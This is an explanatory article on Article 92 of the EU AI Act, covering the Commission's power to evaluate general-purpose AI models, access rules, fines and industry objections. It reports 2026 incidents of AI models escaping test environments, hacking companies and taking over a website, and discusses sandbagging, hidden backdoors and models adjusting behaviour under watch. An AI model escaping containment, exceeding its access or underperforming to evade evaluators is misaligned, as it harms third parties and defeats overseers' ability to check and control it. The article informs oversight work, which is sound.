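# Article 92 of the EU AI Act: the AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models

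## What is Article 92, and when may the AI Office use it?

Article 92 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives the European Commission the power to test general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding agents. The Commission can test them through its AI Office, which supervises these models, or appoint outside experts. It can also require the company offering a model to provide access to it, including its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The power has applied since 2 August 2026.

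The article has seven paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, and only the first sets out when an evaluation may take place. The rest cover experts, access, the contents of an access request and optional talks with the company beforehand.

### The actors

The duty to give access falls on the provider. The Act, as reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or for free. Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU.

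Under Article 92, the "AI Office" may conduct evaluations, while the "Commission" may appoint experts and request access. The difference in wording has no legal weight, because Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and adds that every reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission. The office is therefore not an agency with powers of its own, and when its staff evaluate a model, the evaluation is legally an act of the Commission. In the preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules for evaluations, the European Commission itself writes that Article 92(1) empowers "the Commission".

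*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid between member states and the Commission. For general-purpose models, though, only the Commission has the authority to enforce it. The legislators chose this arrangement to make the best use of expertise concentrated at EU level (European Commission, *Recital 162*). The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board ("the Board"), which consists of member states' representatives, before evaluating a model. Article 92 does not give the Board a veto.

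The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and can warn it of dangerous models. Its members serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can urge the Office to evaluate a model but cannot order it to do so.

### Which models, and what their providers owe

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a rule of thumb from the Act's preamble that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the learned numbers inside it) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Article 92 is about models, and the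 Act has separate rules for the "AI systems" built on them, such as a chatbot with an interface.

The Act singles out some models in this large group as models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class, without proof of such a risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities,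 number of users or access to tools.

All providers of general-purpose models have duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, give information to the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks. Many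 providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties.

### Where evaluation sits among the Commission's powers

Article 92 is the fourth of five consecutive articles that take the Commission from watching a provider to intervening in the market.

Enforcement starts with monitoring under Article 89, which lets the AI Office take whatever steps it needs to check that providers comply. It also lets companies that build on someone else's model complain about that model's provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page lists what a complaint must contain: a contact point for the provider, the facts and provisions at issue, and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. Article 90 lets the scientific panel send its warnings. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 already oblige the provider to draw up, and any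 further information needed to assess compliance. Article 93 follows evaluation under Article 92 and lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission does not always have to evaluate a model under Article 92 before acting under Article 93. Only one of the three measures in Article 93 expressly depends on an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* text, the Commission may ask for risk mitigation where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Requests to comply with the ordinary duties carry no such condition. Even the request to withdraw a model, the harshest of the three, does not require an evaluation, although the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate" would make it hard to justify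 without solid evidence. The evaluation power therefore matters most where a provider may have broken no rule and the concern is the model itself, because the Commission then needs its own findings before it can ask for mitigation.

In an answer about the start of enforcement, the European Commission called its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserved the formal powers in these articles for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient.

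### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92(1) allows an evaluation on two grounds only. Point (a) is about the provider's compliance, and point (b) is about systemic risk.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations under the Act, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 "is insufficient". For example, if the Commission doubts the technical documentation of a mid-sized model, it must first ask for documents, and it may evaluate the model only if the answers don't resolve the doubt.

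The Act does not define "insufficient". An outright refusal to answer would presumably qualify, and so would a complete answer that cannot resolve a technical question, such as whether a safeguard works as the provider describes. The Commission makes the initial judgement. Read literally, the condition refers to information gathered under Article 91, so information a provider volunteered in earlier informal talks would not satisfy it. *Article 91* does mention an optional "structured dialogue" before a request for information, and the Commission could argue that this is enough, but sending the formal request would be safer.

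The systemic-risk ground covers only models with systemic risk, and its purpose is to investigate those risks at EU level. Unlike the other ground, it has no condition about insufficient information, so the Commission can evaluate a model without first requesting documents. The Commission also does not need to suspect an infringement.

For the most advanced models, the two grounds overlap. A provider that overlooked its model's ability to break into computer networks may have breached its duty to assess risks under Article 55, which is a compliance matter. The same ability is also a systemic risk. In such a case, the Commission would have good reason to choose the systemic-risk ground, because it could then act sooner. Article 92(4) requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons when it requests access, so it must specify which ground it is using.

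### The qualified alert

Article 92(1)(b) allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The words "in particular" mark the alert as a typical case, not a requirement. Recital 162 on the European Commission's site similarly states that the AI Office should be able to investigate suspected infringements on its own initiative, after its own monitoring, or at the request of national market surveillance authorities.

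According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Article 92 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. An alert about classification is meant to bring a model into the class that carries the heavier duties.

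An alert has to give reasons and contain at least:

- a contact point for the provider of the model
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

Under the panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), issuing a qualified alert requires the votes of at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 in a panel of 60. If the panel lacks the facts to make its case, it can ask the Commission to demand them from the provider under Article 91(3). An alert does not bind the Commission, which "may" use its powers to assess the matter and can conclude that no evaluation is necessary.

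Article 90 lets the panel warn of a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but the systemic-risk ground in Article 92 covers only models already classified as having systemic risk. If the panel warned about a model below the compute threshold, the Commission would probably have to designate it as a systemic-risk model first, or use the compliance ground and begin with a request for information.

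### Not a licence

Providers do not need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU, and Article 92 does not change this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, but does not have to wait for an answer. An evaluation is an investigation of a particular model for stated reasons, and most models may never undergo one. The Act does provide for some checks before release. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission responsible for pre-market assessment of certain AI systems under its supervision, but that rule does not cover the models those systems are built on.

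Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence points to an infringement.

It is less clear whether Article 92 covers a model that its provider has not yet released. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2(8) more generally exempts research and testing before release from the Act. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and the European Commission has interpreted this duty as beginning before release. If a provider cited the exclusions to resist an access request, the Commission could cite Article 55 in response.

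### When the rules began to apply

Providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The articles for enforcing those duties, which cover monitoring, information requests, evaluation and corrective measures, apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The power to fine providers of general-purpose models applies from the same date.

Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Commission puts this more broadly in its online answers to common questions, saying that the Act "will apply" to those models from that date. If that is right, the Commission cannot evaluate them on either ground before August 2027. A narrower reading would postpone only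 the providers' duties and let the Commission investigate systemic risks in the meantime. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to document their reasoning.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change Article 92. In its online edition of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the European Commission marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and it marks nothing in Articles 91, 92 or 93. Wilson Sonsini also concluded that the Omnibus does not affect the powers that began in August.

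Article 92(6) requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission published them in an Implementing Regulation on 21 July 2026, and they took effect on the twentieth day after publication, 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). This was eight days after the evaluation power began to apply. The delay can hardly have mattered for evaluations on the compliance ground, because the Commission could not request information under Article 91 until 2 August either, and it would have had to receive the answer and find it insufficient before evaluating a model.

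## How does an evaluation proceed, and what has the Commission done since August 2026?

The Commission normally begins an evaluation by requesting documents and information under Article 91. It consults the Board and may hold talks with the provider before adopting a decision that orders access to the model. After testing the model, it can drop the matter, request corrective measures or open proceedings for a fine. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it had not announced an evaluation.

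### From the request for information to the access decision

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission must make such a request before evaluating a model on the compliance ground, but not before evaluating one on the systemic-risk ground.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a further request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101, which governs fines, does not require a second request, so sending one would be a matter of practice.

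The AI Office must then consult the Board, but the Board's view is not binding, so the Office may go ahead against the advice of the member states. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a form or a deadline for the consultation. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Article 92 does not require a meeting, so the Commission could presumably consult the members in writing before then. Skipping the consultation would be risky, because a provider could then ask the EU courts to annul the access decision.

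Before requesting access, the AI Office may also invite the provider to a structured dialogue under Article 92(7) about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. BSA, a trade association of software companies, wanted the Commission to make the dialogue mandatory, but the final rules leave it optional. A mandatory dialogue would have let providers argue for narrower access before any order became binding, but it would also have given unwilling providers a way to delay.

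The access decision is the first step that obliges the provider to open up the model itself. Under Article 92(4), it must contain:

- the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request
- the period within which the provider must give access
- the fines for failing to do so

The Implementing Regulation adds that the decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, which can be extensive. There is no standard deadline. A provider can ask for an extension before its deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the investigation.

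### Testing and what can follow it

Neither text limits how long the testing may last, requires the Commission to publish the results, or describes how an evaluation ends. The Implementing Regulation's article on closing proceedings applies only to proceedings for a fine. If the testers find nothing of concern, the Commission can simply stop.

If the evaluators find a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce it. The provider may offer commitments in talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these binding by decision.

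Proceedings for a fine are formally separate from an evaluation. The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so an evaluation can happen before them, during them or not at all. For example, a company that gave false answers to a request for information could be fined even if nobody had tested its model.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. If a complaint from a company that builds on the model prompted the case, that company may comment before the Commission closes it. The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the corrective measures don't work, if the closing decision rested on misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

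### The fine for refusing access

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation can be fined under Article 101(1)(d). The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies if the provider breaches its substantive duties, gives false answers or ignores a measure under Article 93.

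For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company's turnover, the larger the maximum is as a share of it.

In May 2026 the legal publication Lawfare reported a lower fine for refusing access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 has no such lower tier. The figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

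The fine may be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws are daily sums that build up until a company complies. But the clause that empowers the Commission covers only fines, and periodic payments appear only in the rule on how to set the amount. The Commission therefore has no clear basis for charging a provider daily until it grants access, which would matter if a very large company decided that a single fine was worth paying.

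### Interim measures and the right to reply

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as a ban on offering a model, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Implementing Regulation sets no maximum duration for such an order and does not provide for a hearing beforehand.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected that interim measures go beyond what the Act allows, but the Commission kept them. The objection has some merit, because Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, and a sales ban seems to go further than that. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, legislators included interim measures in the law itself. In the Commission's favour, Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to restrict or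 withdraw a model, so an interim order mainly brings forward a step the legislators foresaw. The EU courts may have to decide the question once the Commission uses an interim measure.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, and the reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The draft had allowed 14 days, but the Commission extended the period after CCIA called that too short. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, although a provider can ask for an extension.

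The provider can reply only in writing. BSA asked for oral hearings, which companies can request in EU competition cases, but did not get them. Without a hearing, a provider could be at a disadvantage when disputing test results, because it may want to question the testers about how they set up an experiment.

Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can also see the Commission's file, but not before. The European Commission grants this access at two levels:

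- The company itself receives every document that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out.
- Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents in full, but they may not pass the contents on to the company.

The right does not extend to internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel, so a provider could not demand to read the panel's internal discussions about its model. The Commission may still use information from these documents if it needs them to prove an infringement.

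The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement is a continuing one, from the day it stops. The period restarts if the Commission requests access to the model, requests information, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. For example, if a provider commits a one-off breach in September 2026, the Commission has until September 2031 to fine it. If the Commission requests access to the model in September 2029, the deadline moves to September 2034. Further restarts cannot move it past September 2036, ten years after the breach, but time during which a case is pending before the Court of Justice does not count.

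### The first case: the summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) reports that both companies had told the Commission before going public. Officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally".

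Another incident came to light in early September. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report and was looking into the matter.

By then the Commission had already used its new powers. In the last week of August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had sent its first requests for information under the Act. It asked developers of the "most advanced" models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. It separately asked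 more than 30 companies about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a similar total from a Commission spokesman, but for safety and copyright requests combined.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

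### One round of requests or two?

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She was most likely describing the August requests, which covered the same subjects, although press reports from October can give the impression that the Commission had only just written to the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the speech and adds that five days earlier Virkkunen had described the first requests to the scientific panel in much the same terms. On the day of the speech, however, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's investigation to the hacks.

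In a later round of questions, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that Uuk summarised in late November. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes requests about the breaches and their effect on EU organisations, and dates them to October.

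The evidence therefore suggests that there were two rounds, a general one in August and a second, probably in October, about the incidents. The date of the second round is less certain than its content.

The European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the same problems: models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself. The panel has not publicly issued a qualified alert about either company.

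On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If Bloomberg is right, the Commission will probably next open proceedings for a fine. That would not in itself be an Article 92 evaluation, although the Commission could order one at any point in the proceedings. According to Uuk, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers has urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission uses all its powers, including evaluations.

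### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The incidents happened during testing, reportedly before the companies had placed the models on the EU market, so they may fall under the Act's exclusions for research and testing before release in Articles 2(8) and 3(63). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as adding that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

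A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted part of this. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison has little support in the Act's text. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market, which under the Act means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. A model that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

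The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, because the duty to assess risks covers those that stem from a model's development. People cited by Stanciuc say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider could reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and that a model still in research is not one. That reply is much weaker once the company releases the model. If the provider's risk assessment for the released model left out a break-in during testing, the Commission could treat the omission as a current breach.

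Any fine would also face a timing problem, because the attacks on Hugging Face and the three companies took place before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine began to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the Commission may not use this power to punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failing, such as poor containment of models under test, continued after that date.

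### What is still missing for an evaluation

These disputes matter less for an evaluation than for a fine, because Article 92 allows the Commission to test a model that is on the market now, even if its suspicions come from events before the model's release. If OpenAI and Anthropic have since released the models involved, or sell others with similar abilities, the Commission can evaluate those.

The systemic-risk ground fits best because the incidents involved both loss of control and cyber offence. On that ground, the Commission would not have to wait for the companies' answers, but it would still have to consult the Board and adopt an access decision for a particular model.

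The Commission could also rely on the compliance ground, but only if it first concludes that the replies to its formal requests are insufficient. According to Constantin, the AI Office had already judged that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. But those documents were not answers to a request under Article 91, so that judgement does not meet the condition. The Commission was still assessing the formal replies in early December.

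## What access can the Commission demand, and who does the testing?

The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the provider's employees have, including access to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the servers it runs on. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. Trade associations criticized the draft access rules as excessive. The Commission kept most of the rules, and made its clearest concession on switching off a provider's logs.

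### The forms of access

Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets programs communicate, and developers use one to send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The Act does not explain the "further" means. Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation gives examples but does not define them, so the explanations below follow ordinary technical usage.

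| Form of access | What it is | What it can show that an ordinary API cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access | Use of the model inside the company, through its own tools | How the model behaves without the filters and limits of the public service |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model | Whether safeguards work the way the documentation describes |
| Model weights | The learned numbers inside the model | What happens inside the model as it answers, and what it can do after further training |
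| Hosting infrastructure | The servers and software that run the model | Whether customers get the version the provider tested, and how well the provider protects it |
| System state | The model's working data in the middle of a task | How its behaviour changes when testers alter those data |
| Employee-level access | Whatever the provider's staff can see and use | Versions and internal tools that the public never sees |

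The list is open-ended, but the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The European Commission can also set minimum technical requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could grant access but allow so few queries per hour that the results mean little. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

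### What deeper access reveals

Researchers usually divide access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and often lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets testers see all of the model's internal signals and change them.

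Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed what each depth of access adds in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The main danger they describe is the false negative, where a model has a dangerous ability that the tests miss. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on how skilfully they choose them. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, these testers may also be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

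Grey-box access helps with both problems. Word probabilities let testers estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer without sampling thousands of responses, and further training can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. With white-box access, testers can also search the model's internal signals for evidence of deception, or alter those signals to see whether hidden behaviour appears. This can uncover backdoors, which are behaviours that only a secret trigger sets off. According to Charnock and colleagues, backdoors are very hard to find from outside, even for testers who have the full training data.

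The evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, there were no known cases of outside evaluators trying it on a closed commercial model. The Commission could therefore demand deeper access to such models than outside evaluators were known to have used, and it would have little experience to draw on.

Deeper access also carries risks. Testers can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and white-box access might let them reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on site.

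Information about a model can matter as much as access to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had published with parts removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue unintended aims. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

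METR had much more internal data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two in the public version of its report, but said in the private version that the true figure was plausibly higher.

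Such gaps support demanding internal documents more than demanding the model's weights. The Commission could request a company's private risk report under Article 91 without evaluating the model.

### The dispute over access

The draft rules, dated 12 March 2026, were open for comment until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The draft, as described in dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, listed the same forms of access as the final text.

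BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to most of the list. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the access "unlimited" and said APIs should be the preferred method, with deeper access a last resort. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, disagreed. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argued that testing through an API alone cannot identify some systemic risks, and that a detailed list would spare the Commission long legal battles over what it may demand.

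#### Source code and weights

BSA wanted source code removed from the Implementing Regulation's list, saying that access to it added little and could expose secrets to competitors. Removing it would not have ended the Commission's power to demand source code, because Article 92(3) itself names it.

The objection to sharing weights was more substantial. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. BSA pointed out that weights are trade secrets and a target for hostile states and organised crime, and that regulators otherwise expect companies to guard them closely. It also feared that governments with weaker legal protections would copy the demand. In its view, a controlled API or a secure environment in the developer's custody would give the AI Office everything it needs.

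Uuk replied with an example from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without the testers noticing. Uuk concluded that the testers would have needed access to the model's internal reasoning to detect this. The example supports giving testers access to the model's reasoning more than access to its weights, although testers with the weights could also look for sandbagging in the model's internal signals.

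The final text keeps weights on the list. It gives the Commission "access to" them, which does not have to mean a copy, and the access decision must set the conditions. The Commission could therefore inspect the weights on the provider's premises or in a secure environment, much as BSA proposed. The security risk will depend on the arrangement the Commission chooses, and the text does not require it to choose the safest one.

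BSA also argued that the voluntary Code of Practice does not require companies to give evaluators their model weights. This is a weak argument against the Commission's power, because the Code covers outside evaluators who contribute to a company's own risk assessment, while Article 92 exists partly for cases where the Commission cannot rely on what the company has provided.

The Code still requires a good deal of access. This access must be "appropriate", a term the Code doesn't define but Charnock and colleagues read as requiring at least black-box access before release. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give evaluators who monitor a model after release access to the version with the fewest safety measures, along with its written reasoning. Where relevant to the risk and the test, evaluation teams must also receive the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before any user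 input), information on training data, and earlier test results.

#### Modifying the system state

BSA wanted the Commission to be able to "inspect" a model's state but not "modify" it. It argued that Article 92 grants a power to evaluate, and that the word "modify" might let officials change how a live product behaves.

The Commission kept the word "modifying" in the final text. Some white-box tests require modification, because testers have to change an internal signal to find out what it does. The text refers to modifying the state "during interaction with the model", which suggests a change within a test session. But it does not expressly rule out changes to the public service, so a provider would have good reason to ask for a separate copy of the model for testing.

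#### Employee-level access

BSA wanted to delete the reference to "all levels of access granted to employees", complaining that nothing tied this access to the purpose of the evaluation. CCIA Europe said the reference went far beyond similar EU laws and would set a dangerous precedent.

The Commission kept the phrase and added that access "is not limited to" these levels. The requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives partly meets BSA's request for a stricter test of what is "necessary and proportionate". For example, if the Commission is investigating a model's hacking skills, it would struggle to justify access to the provider's files on copyright.

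Since then, Anthropic has voluntarily granted similar access. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The arrangement weakens the claim that no company could reasonably give outsiders this much access. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and negotiated the terms, which a provider facing an access decision cannot do.

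#### Provider logs

The draft allowed the Commission to make a provider "disable and remove" any logs that could track the Commission's access. Uuk welcomed this because a provider that can watch the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to pass them.

BSA said the logs were a provider's only way to check that the Commission used its access for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that switching them off could breach the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect its model against cyberattack. BSA suggested a logging procedure agreed by both sides, and CCIA Europe suggested a controlled test environment.

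The industry had a strong case on this point. Even Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, include among the safeguards that make it safe a record of who connected and what they did. If someone stole a model's weights during an evaluation without logs, the theft might be impossible to trace.

The final rule drops the word "remove" and lets the Commission have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission could, for example, let a provider record when testers connected but not what they asked. The Commission still decides how much disabling is necessary, and it does not have to keep its own log in place of the provider's.

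#### Third-party hosting and open-weight models

Many providers do not own the servers that run their models. BSA noted that a model may be available through several cloud companies, and that the provider may have no right to let the Commission into those companies' data centres. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may run in thousands of places the provider knows nothing about. BSA asked the Commission to limit the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and to approach other hosts directly.

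The final text makes no such distinction. This form of access also fits the Act least well, because Article 92(3) refers to access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Only the provider has a duty to give access, so the Commission could not use Article 92 to compel a separate cloud company. Nor could it easily fine a provider for failing to open a building the provider does not control, since a fine requires intent or negligence. The problem is smaller with open-weight models, because the Commission can download the weights and test them on its own machines.

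### Versions without safeguards, and time to test them

Uuk asked the Commission to say explicitly that it may test a model both with and without its safeguards. A test with safeguards shows the risk that remains in normal use, and a test without them shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

The final text does not mention versions without safeguards. If the provider's employees can use such a version, employee-level access should cover it, and companies that signed the Code would find it hard to call the request excessive. It is less clear whether a provider that has no such version must build one. The Commission could try to remove the safeguards itself by further training the model, if it had sufficient access to the weights.

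Uuk also wanted evaluation periods to match the complexity and risk of the model, but the final text sets no minimum length. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often allowed far less. For example, outside evaluators had one week with each of two Claude models released in 2025. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

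The lack of a minimum testing period matters less when the Commission is in charge. Companies often cut outside testing short to meet a release date, but the Commission will usually test a model that is already on the market, and it can set its own timetable in the access decision.

### Who does the testing

If the AI Office wants outside help, Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation gives the Commission three ways to appoint independent experts:

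- It can publish an open call with selection criteria, and use the responses to build a standing list from which it may later pick experts without a new selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

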